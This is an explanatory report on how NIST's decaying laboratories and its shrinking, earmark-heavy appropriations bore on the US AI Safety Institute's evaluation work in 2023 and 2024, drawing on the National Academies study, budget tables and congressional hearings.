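# NIST's decaying buildings, the House subcommittee that funds them, and federal AI safety work

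## How NIST's laboratories fell into disrepair, up to 2023

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a small part of the Department of Commerce, is the measurement and standards agency of the United States. Congress founded it in 1901. Its scientists maintain the national standards for quantities such as mass and length and calibrate instruments for industry and the military. They also sell reference materials, such as infant formula of known fat content, that other laboratories use to check their results. NIST writes voluntary technical guidance that many companies follow, though it does not regulate them. In early 2023 it published a framework for managing the risks of AI systems.

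Later that year, the government set up an AI Safety Institute at NIST to test advanced AI models. By then many of NIST's laboratories had leaking roofs, failing pipes and unreliable power. Judging whether the buildings, the budget or something else held back this testing requires knowing what was wrong with the buildings and where the repair money had to come from.

The fullest account of the condition of NIST's buildings is *Technical Assessment of the Capital Facility Needs* (2023), a study by outside experts for the National Academies, a private nonprofit body that advises the US government on science. NIST has two main campuses. In Gaithersburg, Maryland, construction began in 1961, and 26 of the 62 buildings and structures date from 1962 to 1966. The campus in Boulder, Colorado, is about a third of that size by floor area and a decade older. Laboratories fill about 80 percent of the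 space. Precise measurement needs steady temperature, humidity and power, clean air and a floor that does not shake. The experts judged that only one of Boulder's eleven research buildings, opened in 2012, could provide these conditions.

### How Congress pays for NIST

NIST's money comes from the yearly spending act for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS). The act also funds the Census Bureau, the FBI, the federal prisons, NASA and the National Science Foundation, among other agencies, according to *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (James, 2026). In fiscal 2023, which ran from October 2022 to September 2023, NIST received about $1.7 billion and NASA $25.6 billion.

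The President sends Congress a budget request each year. The House CJS Subcommittee, a panel of the House Appropriations Committee, drafts the House version of the spending bill, and its Senate counterpart drafts another. Negotiators agree on a single text and publish it with an explanatory statement, which divides the money within each account and lists earmarks, the sums that individual members direct to named projects. If no agreement is ready by October 1, agencies usually run on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that funds them at roughly the previous year's level.

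NIST's share is divided into separate accounts. The research account (Scientific and Technical Research and Services) pays for laboratory programs and staff, including work on AI. The construction account (Construction of Research Facilities) pays for buildings, and another account supports manufacturers. The National Academies explained that the construction account includes money for new buildings and major renovations, as well as a repair line (Safety, Capacity, Maintenance, and Major Repairs) for routine upkeep and smaller renovations. Since fiscal 2022, the construction account has also included earmarks for buildings that NIST does not own.

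Federal law lets an agency spend an appropriation only on the purposes Congress specified, and move money between accounts only where a statute allows it. The CJS act usually lets the Commerce Department transfer a few percent. So NIST's director could not cancel research projects to rebuild a laboratory, or hire a large AI staff with money meant for roof repairs.

The research and construction accounts are not completely separate. NIST charges overhead on its own spending, including research, to pay for utilities, cleaning and administration. In 2012 it began to charge overhead on construction spending too, at a rate of 1 percent, which had risen to 4.5 percent by fiscal 2021. The facilities office got back less of this money than was charged. The research account could not pay to replace bad buildings, but they cost it money every year because research groups bought their own backup power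 and scientists spent paid hours on repairs.

### Two decades of warnings

NIST has had a construction account since 1995 and a budget line for repairs since fiscal 1998. In 2002 the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, outside advisers who review NIST under a 1988 law, called the funding of NIST's buildings "alarming" and "critical." NIST then had about $45 million for repairs, in 2022 prices, and no money for major renovation. The committee repeated the warning every year for the next two decades.

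When NIST asked for repair money for fiscal 2009, it gave the example of calibrating precision pressure gauges, a fairly simple job on which the accuracy of airplane altimeters depends. NIST said that vibration, poor temperature control and black grit from a 40-year-old ventilation system were interfering with this work. It acknowledged that recent increases in its repair budget had brought some improvement, but said air-handling and piping systems were failing far more often than five years earlier.

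The 2009 stimulus law then brought a burst of money, much of it for new buildings, which also need upkeep. By February 2020, floor area had grown 27 percent in twenty years on a roughly flat budget, according to *Facilities Overview*, a briefing by the head of NIST's facilities office (Vaughn, 2020). About 58 percent of facilities were in poor to critical condition, and the backlog of deferred maintenance, meaning repairs due but not done, stood at $774.4 million. Vaughn counted a $598 million shortfall in maintenance money over ten years, which would account for most of the backlog.

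As a remedy, Vaughn proposed steady funding of $175 million to $228 million a year, with $60 million to $80 million for major renovation and $115 million to $148 million for operations and upkeep. The $115 million upkeep figure is based on a 1990 guideline that owners of public buildings should spend 2 to 4 percent of replacement value each year on routine maintenance. In a plan sent to Congress that October, NIST calculated that eleven priority projects would take 26 years and cost $2.03 billion at $80 million a year, but would take 34 years and cost $2.51 billion at $60 million a year.

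Two months later Congress passed the fiscal 2021 act, which raised NIST's research budget 5 percent, to $788 million, and cut its construction account by one-third, to $80 million. Much of the research increase went to quantum science and AI. In the accompanying report, Congress asked NIST to hire an independent body to assess what its campuses needed.

The House CJS Subcommittee knew about the problem. Members pressed the Commerce Secretary about the backlog at a hearing in May 2021, and in June 2022 NIST briefed the subcommittee's chairman, Matt Cartwright of Pennsylvania, on a recovery plan that would cost $420 million to $550 million a year. Actual funding was far lower, as figures from the National Academies and from Thomas (2023), in *Study Sounds Alarm on Decaying NIST Facilities*, show:

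| Fiscal year | Construction account | For NIST's own buildings | Earmarks for outside projects | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about $120 million | about $120 million | none | National Academies (worked back from the one-third cut) |
| 2021 | $80 million | $80 million | none | National Academies |
| 2022 | $206 million | $80 million | $126 million | National Academies |
| 2023 | $462 million | $130 million | about $332 million (remainder) | Thomas |

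The construction account grew almost sixfold in two years, but most of the new money went to universities and other outside bodies. NIST's own share rose by $50 million, all of it for repairs. Of the $80 million for fiscal 2022, routine upkeep took $56.3 million, leaving about $24 million for renovation and the backlog. In 2002, most of the $45 million was available for such work.

It is harder to say whether earmarks took money away from NIST. The National Academies thought they came at the expense of its buildings. A NIST official quoted by Thomas was less sure, saying that earmarks generally come on top of what NIST would otherwise get but may also take up room in the budget that could have gone to NIST's projects. The budget figures are consistent with either view. In fiscal 2022 the President requested $140 million for construction and NIST got $80 million for its own buildings, the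 same as before earmarks returned. In fiscal 2023 it got $10 million more than the request. Earmarks certainly add work for NIST's staff, who have to administer the outside grants and audit the projects without any overhead money for doing so.

### What the National Academies found in 2023

NIST signed the contract for the independent study in September 2021. The National Academies appointed a committee of about a dozen people with backgrounds in architecture, construction, facility management, federal budgeting and metrology, the science of measurement. The committee held ten meetings, toured both campuses, questioned NIST's researchers and interviewed four other research organizations about how they maintain their buildings. The study came out in February 2023.

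The study relied on NIST's own data on the condition of its buildings and was not an audit. The panel lacked the time to rank the buildings itself and endorsed NIST's ranking. It examined no alternatives to NIST's plan because it thought that more options would only delay the work. Decades of data had not persuaded anyone, so the panel also tried to persuade by describing what the country was losing. The damage it saw is not in doubt, and when it compared NIST's preliminary building costs with those of similar industrial laboratories, the two were within 6 percent of each other. But the panel was sympathetic to NIST, and the sums it recommended are NIST's own estimates, which it had reviewed.

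The best-known finding is that 63 percent of research facilities and 69 percent of the others fell below the Commerce Department's standard. The standard uses a condition index:

condition index = 1 − (cost of needed repairs ÷ cost of replacing the building)

Mission-critical buildings, including laboratories, should score at least 90 percent on the index, and other buildings at least 80 percent. A building can fall short without being in ruins. For example, a laboratory that would cost $100 million to replace and needs $12 million of repairs scores 88 percent. The index can also understate a building's problems, because it mainly counts the cost of restoring what the original designers intended. A 1966 laboratory in perfect repair would still lack the climate control that current experiments require. NIST estimated that 86 percent of its technical staff worked in laboratory buildings in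 poor or critical condition.

Kent Rochford, a member of the committee, put the backlog at $834 million when presenting the study, according to Federal News Network's *Leaky roofs, power outages are symptoms of deferred maintenance at NIST*, but the study's chapter on funding gives $1.5 billion. Vaughn's 2020 briefing listed about $1.5 billion of capital projects alongside the $774.4 million of deferred maintenance, so the larger figure may include renovation as well as repair, though that is a guess. The $834 million figure fits better with NIST's earlier count.

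Reports also give different figures for the recommended yearly sum because it has two parts. Nextgov's *NIST Facilities ‘Well Overdue’ for Modernization, Report Says* (2023) lists $300 million to $400 million a year for large projects to bring the campuses up to modern standards, and another $120 million to $150 million a year for the repair budget line, to stop further decay. The total is $420 million to $550 million, or roughly $500 million, a year for at least 12 years.

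Twelve years looks too short to finish the work. The thirty or so large projects total $5.125 billion, but $400 million a year for 12 years provides only $4.8 billion, and NIST scheduled $1.2 billion of the work for after 2033. NIST had also assumed no inflation in 2023 and 2024, when forecasts of construction inflation ranged from 8 to 25 percent a year.

Congress had come closer to this plan on repairs than on rebuilding. The $130 million it provided for repairs in fiscal 2023 was within the recommended range, although the committee suspected that the range was too low and wanted to start at $150 million. Congress provided nothing for large projects on NIST's campuses. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 had authorized $200 million a year for NIST construction, but an authorization only permits spending, and appropriators still have to provide the money.

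### How a bad building spoils a measurement

One Gaithersburg laboratory calibrates the ruler-like scales that link American chipmakers and aerospace companies to the standard meter. The accuracy of its instrument depends on how much the air bends and slows light, which changes with temperature and humidity. An enclosure keeps the instrument's temperature steady to about a thousandth of a degree, but the 1966 building has no humidity control, and home humidifiers are not enough. About 20 percent of the time, the air is outside the permitted range and staff cannot calibrate anything.

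In Boulder, a NIST team makes superconducting radiation sensors that help security agencies identify nuclear materials. Low winter humidity let static electricity build up in the 1950s room where the team packaged them, and the charge destroyed sensors despite the staff's precautions. The team lost three months before it traced the fault and brought in humidifiers.

The most cited case is an experiment on quantum entanglement, also in Boulder. Entangled objects are linked so closely that neither has a separate state of its own, and outside disturbances easily break the link. A NIST team entangled microscopic resonators in a renovated wing of Building 1 and won *Physics World*'s Breakthrough of the Year prize for 2021. The researchers said that they could never have done it in their old laboratory, in an unrenovated wing, and that they would have finished 18 months sooner had they started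 in the renovated one. The 18 months is the team's own estimate, which the National Academies study repeated unchanged. Still, the comparison between two wings of the same building is about as fair as any in the study.

Old pipes endangered newer laboratories too. The Kibble balance in Gaithersburg compares the weight of a mass with an electromagnetic force, and its measurements helped scientists redefine the kilogram in 2019. It was housed in a $10 million facility in a building from 2003. A steel room shielded it from stray electromagnetic fields, and air springs could float the 60-ton concrete block beneath it to isolate it from ground vibrations. In 2018 a water main from the 1960s broke during heavy rain. More than a meter of water built up behind the steel walls and buckled them, and the block could no longer float. The experiment stopped for over a year. When it resumed, its measurement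 uncertainty had doubled because nobody could repair the float mechanism.

Power cuts disrupt research for much longer than they last. Boulder had 20 outages or surges between August 2019 and April 2020. The facilities office estimated the losses at $9 million and 47,000 hours of researchers' time. After one glitch, the quantum computing group needed two weeks to reset its experiment. In interviews, staff across the laboratories told the committee that bad conditions reduced their productivity by 10 to 40 percent, typically about 20 percent, though these were impressions and nobody measured the loss.

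NIST's offices also fell into disrepair. Its director, Laurie Locascio, told the advisory panel in February 2023 that she had not worked in her office since November. Thomas reported that the headquarters building in Gaithersburg, which had room for about 500 people, was "basically shut down."

The committee blamed more than twenty years of low funding. It faulted Congress and also Presidents, who had requested only a fraction of what the facilities office said it needed. It found no evidence that the office itself had caused the decline, but it had not examined how well the office spent its money, which was outside the committee's task.

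### Computing and AI before the AI Safety Institute

Nearly all the lost research in the study involved physical instruments. The closest case to AI evaluation, which tests AI models for their capabilities and potential harms, was NIST's work on face recognition. The original switchgear in the older Gaithersburg laboratories is unsafe, so electricians have to cut power to a whole building before they work on it. Yearly maintenance took operations offline for a month, which stopped all biometric testing, including tests of commercial face-recognition software, and delayed results that police forces use. A failing building could therefore halt software tests, at least where the work depended on computers on campus.

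The computer network was also in poor shape. Vaughn reported in 2020 that staff in Boulder carried hard drives between locations by hand because the network could not transmit their files, and AI was among the fields whose data needs had outgrown it. An upgrade was estimated to cost $40 million. NIST's leaders had made the facilities office responsible for the network without adding enough money to cover it, so network upgrades had to be paid for from the same funds as roof and pipe repairs. In NIST's list of large projects, a $50 million parking garage with a data center ranked eighth.

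The House Science Committee, which oversees NIST but does not fund it, discussed both NIST's buildings and AI at a hearing on May 10, 2023. Locascio presented a fiscal 2024 request of $262.1 million for construction, according to the transcript, *An Overview of the Budget Proposal* (House Science Committee, 2024). That was about double what NIST's buildings had received the year before, but well short of $420 million, the low end of the recommended range. Zoe Lofgren of California, the committee's senior Democrat, said that leaking roofs and exploding pipes had ruined millions of dollars' worth of equipment, and urged her colleagues to press for the money.

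The increase for AI was far smaller. Suzanne Bonamici, a Democrat from Oregon, pointed out that it was only $5 million and asked what message that sent. Locascio answered that NIST would focus the money on its AI risk framework and the risks of generative AI. Lofgren noted in her written statement that NIST had produced that framework with "limited resources and only a handful of staff."

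## The AI Safety Institute arrives as the budget is cut, 2023 to 2024

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that gave NIST much more AI work than its budget request that spring had planned for. NIST had 270 days to issue guidelines and best practices for developing and deploying safe AI, according to Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023). The deadline was July 26, 2024, according to a timeline by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. By then NIST had to extend its AI risk framework and its advice on secure software to cover generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. It also had to create benchmarks for evaluating what AI systems can do, and guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

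In November, around the time of an international AI Safety Summit in the United Kingdom, the Commerce Department announced that NIST would house a new US AI Safety Institute (AISI). Neither the executive order nor the announcement brought new money. A president cannot appropriate funds by executive order, and Congress had not passed a budget for fiscal 2024, which had begun on October 1. NIST ran on continuing resolutions until March 2024. The $5 million increase for AI in the pending budget request was partly for new testbeds to benchmark and evaluate AI systems, according to Locascio's testimony to the House Science Committee. But NIST had planned that increase before the order was issued or the institute was announced.

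In January 2024, Republican senators Todd Young and Mike Rounds and Democratic senators Martin Heinrich and Maria Cantwell asked Senate appropriators for $10 million to set up AISI, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024). The senators wrote that NIST would use the money to hire experts in red-teaming and capability evaluation, speed up work on testing environments, form a joint research center on evaluation methods and support a consortium of outside organizations. Representatives Haley Stevens and Jay Obernolte made a parallel request in the House, described in Stevens' *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million*.

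The senators said the list reflected their understanding of NIST's plans, so it is some evidence of what NIST thought AISI lacked. Hiring was first on the list and buildings were not on it, but a request for research money was unlikely to include building repairs.

### The Washington Post story

On March 6, 2024, the *Washington Post* reported on the state of NIST's campuses and its ability to carry out Biden's order. According to a second-hand account from the Daily Caller News Foundation (2024), a conservative news service, the *Post* interviewed more than a dozen people, including current and former employees and administration officials, some anonymously. They described black mold, repeated blackouts, leaks, floods, unreliable internet and thin staffing at the Maryland and Colorado campuses.

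The account names two former employees, both of whom left NIST in 2018. James Fekete, who had run the applied chemicals and materials division, said staff covered a microscope with a tarp when they expected rain. Kent Rochford, a former acting director, described a bucket under a roof leak, dust blowing in through windows that did not seal, and dehumidifiers from Home Depot. Rochford's field is optics, and he served on the National Academies committee that studied the buildings in 2023.

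The 2023 study had documented much the same conditions, so there is little reason to doubt either man about the buildings. But they worked on materials and physics and had left five years before AISI existed, so they could not have known from their own work how the institute was doing. The Daily Caller's account mentions no AI test stopped by a leak or blackout. Unreliable internet and thin staffing would matter more to software testers than a wet microscope would, but the account gives no details of either problem.

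Charlie Andrews, a Commerce Department spokesman, told the *Post* that NIST "has been effectively carrying out its responsibilities" under the order, but acknowledged that fully addressing the issues AI raised would take more resources in the long term. The White House pointed the Daily Caller to a post claiming that the administration had met every milestone in the order so far, and that NIST was not doing its AI work in any of the facilities the *Post* had described. The administration had an interest in defending its own order, but the claim about location is specific. If it is right, most of the damage in the story had no direct effect on AI evaluation.

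### The physics laboratories in Boulder

A National Academies panel had reviewed some of the worst buildings shortly before. The Academies published its findings in January 2024 as *An Assessment of the Divisions of the Physical Measurement Laboratory*. NIST commissions such reviews of its laboratories every year. This one covered the physics laboratory's four divisions in Boulder but not its five in Maryland. Robert Austin, a Princeton physicist, chaired the panel of two dozen researchers and engineers from universities, industry and other laboratories, who toured the site and questioned NIST's scientists.

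The panel found excellent research in failing buildings. Taylor (2024), in *Decaying Facilities Threaten NIST's Physics Labs, Panel Finds*, highlighted its warning about JILA, a quantum research institute that NIST runs jointly with the University of Colorado. The panel thought JILA was very close to the point where it could no longer put off repairs and remain successful, and had probably already passed it. Leaders of the NIST division there said that $200 million for construction and renovation would "barely" bring the facilities up to the standard of similar institutes abroad. Their estimate is more than NIST received for all its own buildings in any year from 2020 to 2023.

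In the Applied Physics Division, power failures ruined long experiments in one laboratory. Staff installed an alarm so they could rush in at any hour to reset the equipment. The panel also said the state of the buildings made hiring harder, especially when competing for the strongest candidates.

Some of this repeats older evidence, such as the 2023 study's estimate of lost working time, which the panel cited without measuring the loss again. The panel's other main concerns were staffing and safety. Several programs had too few people, and the panel wanted better human resources support on site. It also judged that the laboratory did not adequately protect staff and visitors, and singled out laser safety in one division.

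The panel said little about AI, but it advised the Applied Physics Division to consider bringing in its own AI expertise "rather than just relying on" NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, a separate part of the agency. This suggests that NIST kept most of its AI specialists outside the physics laboratories in the review. That fits the White House's reply to the *Post*, though it does not show where AISI's staff worked or in what conditions.

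### What the House proposed

The House CJS Subcommittee's fiscal 2024 bill predates the institute. The House Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Materials for the Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* are dated October 31, 2023, the day after Biden signed his order. The bill would have given NIST about $1.477 billion, $150.3 million less than the year before. It would have raised the research account by $66.9 million and the manufacturing account by $25 million, but cut construction by $242.3 million, to $220 million.

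This would have more than halved the construction account, but not necessarily NIST's repair budget. About $332 million of the account had gone to earmarks in fiscal 2023. The House could have taken the whole cut out of earmarks, kept NIST's $130 million for repairs and still had $90 million left for earmarks.

NIST's own research also gained less than the research account's $66.9 million increase, because $118.5 million of the new total was earmarked for outside projects. The American Institute of Physics, in *FY23 Budget Outcomes* (2023), counted $395 million of earmarks across NIST's budget in fiscal 2023. Subtracting the construction earmarks leaves about $63 million in the research account. Growth in earmarks would therefore have accounted for about $56 million of the increase, leaving NIST's own research with a rise of about $11 million, or roughly 1 percent.

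The House bill would have required NIST to spend at least $15 million on AI. NIST had spent about $34 million on AI research in fiscal 2022, according to AIP, and Congress had told it to add at least $4 million in 2023. The agency could have spent more than the minimum, but the bill would have protected less than half of the existing program. The committee praised NIST's AI risk framework and encouraged the agency to keep assessing whether AI systems can be trusted.

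### What Congress passed

Negotiators released the final bill on March 3, 2024, three days before the *Post* story. Biden signed it on March 9, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2024 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*. NIST got $1.46 billion, slightly less than the House had proposed and about 10 percent less than in fiscal 2023.

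MeriTalk (2024), a trade publication, traced the cuts to science agencies to the debt-ceiling deal of June 2023, which held non-defense spending close to its 2023 level. The deal only partly explains NIST's cut, because the CJS act as a whole shrank by 1.4 percent and NIST lost a much larger share than the average agency it funds.

The explanatory statement divided the $168 million construction account into $87.758 million for repairs at NIST and $80.242 million in earmarks for outside projects. It put another $222.841 million of earmarks in the research account. The earmarks totaled $303 million, just over a fifth of NIST's budget. Axios' *Congress stuffs NIST's budget with hundreds of millions in earmarks* gives the same total and reports that senators alone directed $218 million of it, so the House was not the main source. The projects included university research centers, science teaching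 equipment and biopharmaceutical equipment.

The headline cut covers both NIST's own money and these outside projects, so the table lists them separately. The research figures come from subtracting earmarks and the other accounts from published totals, and could be off by a few million dollars.

| Part of NIST's budget | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research, NIST's own | about $890 million | about $857 million | −$33 million |
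| Research, earmarks | about $63 million | $223 million | +$160 million |
| Construction, NIST's own buildings | $130 million | $88 million | −$42 million |
| Construction, earmarks | about $332 million | $80 million | −$252 million |
| Manufacturing programs | $212 million | $212 million | none |
| Total | about $1,627 million | $1,460 million | −$167 million |

More than half of the $167 million cut fell on outside projects, whose funding dropped by about $92 million. NIST's own budget fell by about $75 million, or 6 percent, from roughly $1.23 billion to $1.16 billion. AIP's count of the 2023 budget without earmarks or one-time funds was also about $1.23 billion, which supports the subtraction. (AIP also gave $930 million for core research that year, but that figure does not fit its own total.)

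The published totals can be misleading. NIST's research account grew by about 13 percent, to $1.08 billion, in a year when the agency's laboratories had about 4 percent less to spend. Earmarks had moved from the construction account, where they shrank, to the research account, where they more than tripled.

The case that earmarks took money from NIST is stronger for fiscal 2024 than for the two years before, because NIST's own research and repairs both lost money under a tight spending limit. Even without earmarks, though, Congress might have given the money to NASA or the FBI instead. People who spoke to Axios said the cut would make it hard for NIST to carry out all its assignments, and called the "earmarked reductions" especially harmful.

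NIST also administered far larger sums that it could not use to make up the difference. The House materials list $6.3 billion of CHIPS Act money for fiscal 2024, mostly to support the semiconductor industry, with only $29 million for measurement research at NIST.

### Repair money against the backlog

NIST got a third of the construction money it had requested for its own buildings. The request included increases of $50 million to modernize the plant that supplies utilities to the Gaithersburg campus, $30 million to replace heating and ventilation systems there, and $48.6 million for other repairs and better research space. These three increases totaled $128.6 million, but NIST received only $87.8 million for all its repairs. As in the year before, Congress provided nothing for the large rebuilding projects that the National Academies had recommended.

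By then the backlog of deferred maintenance was nearly $900 million, according to Axios, up from $834 million in early 2023. The new repair money was about a tenth of that, and it also had to cover routine upkeep. If upkeep cost $56.3 million, as it did in fiscal 2022, about $31 million was left for overdue repairs. At that rate NIST would need almost 30 years to clear the backlog, even if nothing else broke and prices never rose.

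NIST still had another $57.4 million for repairs left over from earlier years. That brought the repair money available in fiscal 2024 to about $145 million, near the top of the range the National Academies had recommended. Because of this one-time money, repairs did not have to slow down immediately.

### The $10 million for AISI

The final act allowed NIST to spend "up to $10,000,000" on AISI. Young and the other three senators welcomed "$10 million in initial funding" in Senator Todd Young's *Young, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, called the money a down payment in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First of Its Kind Funding*. Schumer's announcement kept the words "up to." In the act, those words set a ceiling on what NIST could spend on AISI from its existing research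 budget. The provision did not add $10 million to that budget or require NIST to spend any of it on AISI.

The same $10 million also had to cover NIST's duties under the executive order, according to MeriTalk. Even the full amount would have been less than 1 percent of NIST's budget, and outside projects received thirty times as much. In fiscal 2023, a single earmark provided $45 million for a computing facility for water research at the University of Alabama.

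AISI competed for this money with NIST's other research programs, not with roof and pipe repairs. If NIST gave the institute the full $10 million, those programs would lose that amount on top of the $33 million cut.

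## Did the buildings or the budget limit AI evaluation in 2024?

By May 2024 NIST was spending $6 million on AISI, less than the $10 million Congress had allowed. People outside the agency had doubted for months that it could afford its AI work. Early that year, Government Executive's *Can NIST get it all done?* quoted Heather West of the law firm Venable, who predicted that NIST's "resource constraints will become very clear at some point." Varun Krovi of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, said the agency's funding was small relative to its new responsibilities. VentureBeat's *Biden appoints AI Safety Institute leaders as NIST funding concerns linger* reported in February that it was still unclear where AISI's money would come from.

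West and Krovi talked about time, money and people. The *Washington Post* story in March added the buildings. There are four ways in which NIST's condition could have held back AI evaluation:

- **Disruption:** leaks, power cuts or network failures could have stopped tests.
- **Hiring:** bad conditions could have driven away the specialists AISI needed.
- **Competition for money:** repairs and other research could have taken funds that AISI would otherwise have received.
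- **Reliance on companies:** a poor agency might have leaned on AI developers for staff and computers, and lost its independence from them.

### The May 2024 hearing

The House Science Committee questioned Locascio about NIST's budget on May 22, 2024. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Frank Lucas* (2024), the committee's Republican chairman called NIST a small agency whose resources were "spread exceptionally thin." He feared that its new AI duties would draw attention away from its core programs and that the short deadlines in Biden's order would make it rush.

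Lofgren (2024), in *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement for Hearing on NIST's Priorities*, put more weight on the buildings. She said they were making the agency less effective, hurting morale and in some cases putting staff "in real danger." She also said the cost of clearing the maintenance backlog would exceed NIST's research spending for the first time that year. That is plausible, because NIST (2024), in written answers after the hearing, put the backlog at over $1.1 billion for fiscal 2023. That was slightly more than the whole research account, including earmarks, and well above the figure Axios had reported in March.

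Locascio told the committee that the 2024 budget had forced NIST to "stop hiring and filling gaps," according to FedScoop's *NIST would 'have to consider' workforce reductions if appropriations cut goes through* (2024). Taylor (2024) reported in *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges* that NIST had also reduced its number of students and postdocs. Locascio's examples of stalled work, none of them in AI, were in NIST's core standards program, electric vehicles, and clinical and biological standards.

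Two Democrats, Suzanne Bonamici and Gabe Amo, asked how AISI would have to shrink if its funding stayed low. Locascio gave the $6 million figure and said it would be "very, very tough" to continue without more. Nextgov's *NIST's emerging tech work will be 'very difficult' without sustained funding* quotes her calling AI a "very big job" that NIST could hardly do for the country without the money. But she said NIST was "fully on track" to meet the requirements of the executive order and set up the institute.

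Both statements can be true. The order's early deadlines mostly called for guidelines and other documents, which a small staff can write, while testing new models as they come out costs money every year. Locascio was also asking Congress for $50 million for AI in fiscal 2025, so she had reason to present NIST as both competent and short of funds.

### What AISI delivered

Elizabeth Kelly, a former White House economic adviser who had helped write Biden's order, became AISI's director in February 2024. The institute published its strategy in May. When Lucas asked why the strategy had taken so long, NIST answered that Kelly had needed the three months to build a team and consult outsiders.

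NIST met the July 26 deadline. It published final guidance on secure software development, a generative AI supplement to its risk framework, and a plan for work on international AI standards. AISI also released a draft guide to help developers prevent deliberate misuse of their most advanced models. Five days later, Kelly described these documents in CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), an interview at the Washington think tank, and said no agency had missed a deadline under the order.

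On August 29 AISI announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that would give it access to each company's major new models before and after their release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. AISI and the UK's AI Safety Institute then jointly tested two models before their release: an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out on October 22, and OpenAI's o1, which came out on December 5. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) assessed o1's abilities in biology, cyber operations, and software and AI development.

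In a third, more modest exercise, AISI and its counterparts in the UK and Singapore tested Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone could already download, on three public benchmarks, including one of grade-school math problems. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes said the aim was to work out common methods, and it did not expect new findings about safety.

AISI had therefore begun the work it was created for within about thirteen months of its announcement, in the same year as the budget cut and with NIST's buildings still in disrepair. NIST could do at least some of the job under these conditions, but it is unclear whether AISI could have tested more models, or tested them more thoroughly, under better ones. NIST called its testing of unreleased models a pilot and told Congress that more money would turn it into "a reliable apparatus."

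### Leaks, power cuts and networks

The best official support for a link between the buildings and AI is the NIST director's written testimony for the May hearing, *Examining NIST's Priorities for 2025 and Beyond* (Locascio, 2024). Locascio told the committee that NIST was taking on more and more responsibilities, "from AI to quantum science and beyond," and that its degraded facilities were "hindering" its ability to keep up.

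Her examples were all physical, however. A radiation calibration service in Gaithersburg was not operating because its rooms lacked adequate climate control. Roof leaks had destroyed microscopes worth millions of dollars. In Boulder, power failures and spikes were damaging equipment in a laboratory that develops energy-saving electronics. The National Academies had reported similar losses the year before. According to AIP, these included a $6 million electron microscope destroyed by power outages and a $2.5 million one destroyed by water leaks.

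This evidence does not apply to AI evaluation. To test a language model, staff typically send it questions or tasks, often over a network, and then score its output. They need computers, electricity, a good connection and access to the model, but not a vibration-free floor or an air temperature held to within a fraction of a degree. A power cut can interrupt a test, but it will not ruin the model, and staff can usually start again or work somewhere else.

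The network is a more serious concern. Locascio testified that part of the repair money requested for fiscal 2025 would modernize NIST's computer networks to meet future demands, "particularly for AI," biotechnology and other data-heavy fields. The slow network in Boulder and the yearly halt to face-recognition tests had already shown that the campuses could hold back some computing work.

Whether the buildings held back AISI depends on where its staff worked and which computers they used, and there is little public evidence about either. By May 2024 the institute had "recently established a presence" in the San Francisco area, according to NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*. NIST did not say how many people worked there or in Gaithersburg. It is unclear whose computers AISI used for its tests. The White House had said in March that NIST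 was not doing its AI work in the facilities the *Post* described.

The evidence that buildings disrupted AI evaluation is therefore indirect for NIST as a whole, and there is none for AISI. Locascio did not mention a lost or delayed AI test when she asked Congress for repair money, though an example would have strengthened her case.

### Hiring and morale

Leaking offices could harm AI evaluation more by discouraging people from working at NIST than by stopping tests, since most AI specialists can work elsewhere. Lofgren's remark about morale and the Boulder review panel's warning about hiring both support this. But the panel was concerned with physicists, who would have worked in the failing laboratories, and neither source covers AI staff.

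Better evidence points to pay and personnel rules. In February 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how NIST recruits and keeps staff. The Federation of American Scientists' *A NIST Foundation to Support the Agency's AI Mandate* uses that audit to list the agency's problems, and the list does not include buildings: strong competition for technical talent, pay below private-sector levels, a gender-imbalanced culture and the loss of knowledge when people leave. Government Executive reported that the auditors also thought NIST should do more to check whether its special hiring and pay arrangements were working.

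The audit came out nine months before AISI existed, and AISI did recruit some well-known people. In April 2024, the Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* listed five additions to AISI's leadership, including Paul Christiano as head of AI safety. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Kelly said in July that AISI was also recruiting top researchers from MIT and Stanford.

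These appointments show that some experts would take the job despite the pay and anything they had read about the mold, but not how many others turned it down. Attracting a few leaders to a new institute with a prominent mission is also easier than filling dozens of ordinary technical posts.

The evidence on how the buildings affected recruitment is indirect and comes from a different group of scientists. The evidence on the budget is direct for the agency as a whole, since Locascio said the cut had stopped hiring. It is uncertain how far the freeze applied to AISI, which was still adding senior staff the month after the budget passed.

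### Competition for money

Advocates for AISI mostly argued for funding. More than 80 companies, universities and other groups signed a letter asking Congress to fund NIST's fiscal 2025 request, including its funding for AISI, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025) cited the *Post*'s story about the decaying laboratories but argued that NIST "cannot execute its new responsibilities without appropriate funding."

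In its written answers, NIST confirmed the $33 million cut to its own research. Because Congress did not pass the budget until almost halfway through the fiscal year, the agency could no longer save much on salaries, so it cut grants, contracts and travel instead. Grants and similar awards were to lose $12.3 million. The cuts included the $3.8 million that a forensic-science center led by Iowa State University had expected for its tenth and final year.

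NIST tried to spare the fields that Congress had marked as priorities, including "critical and emerging technologies," which covers AI, so much of the cut fell on other research. This was close to what Lucas feared, since the AI duties put NIST's older programs at risk at least as much as the reverse.

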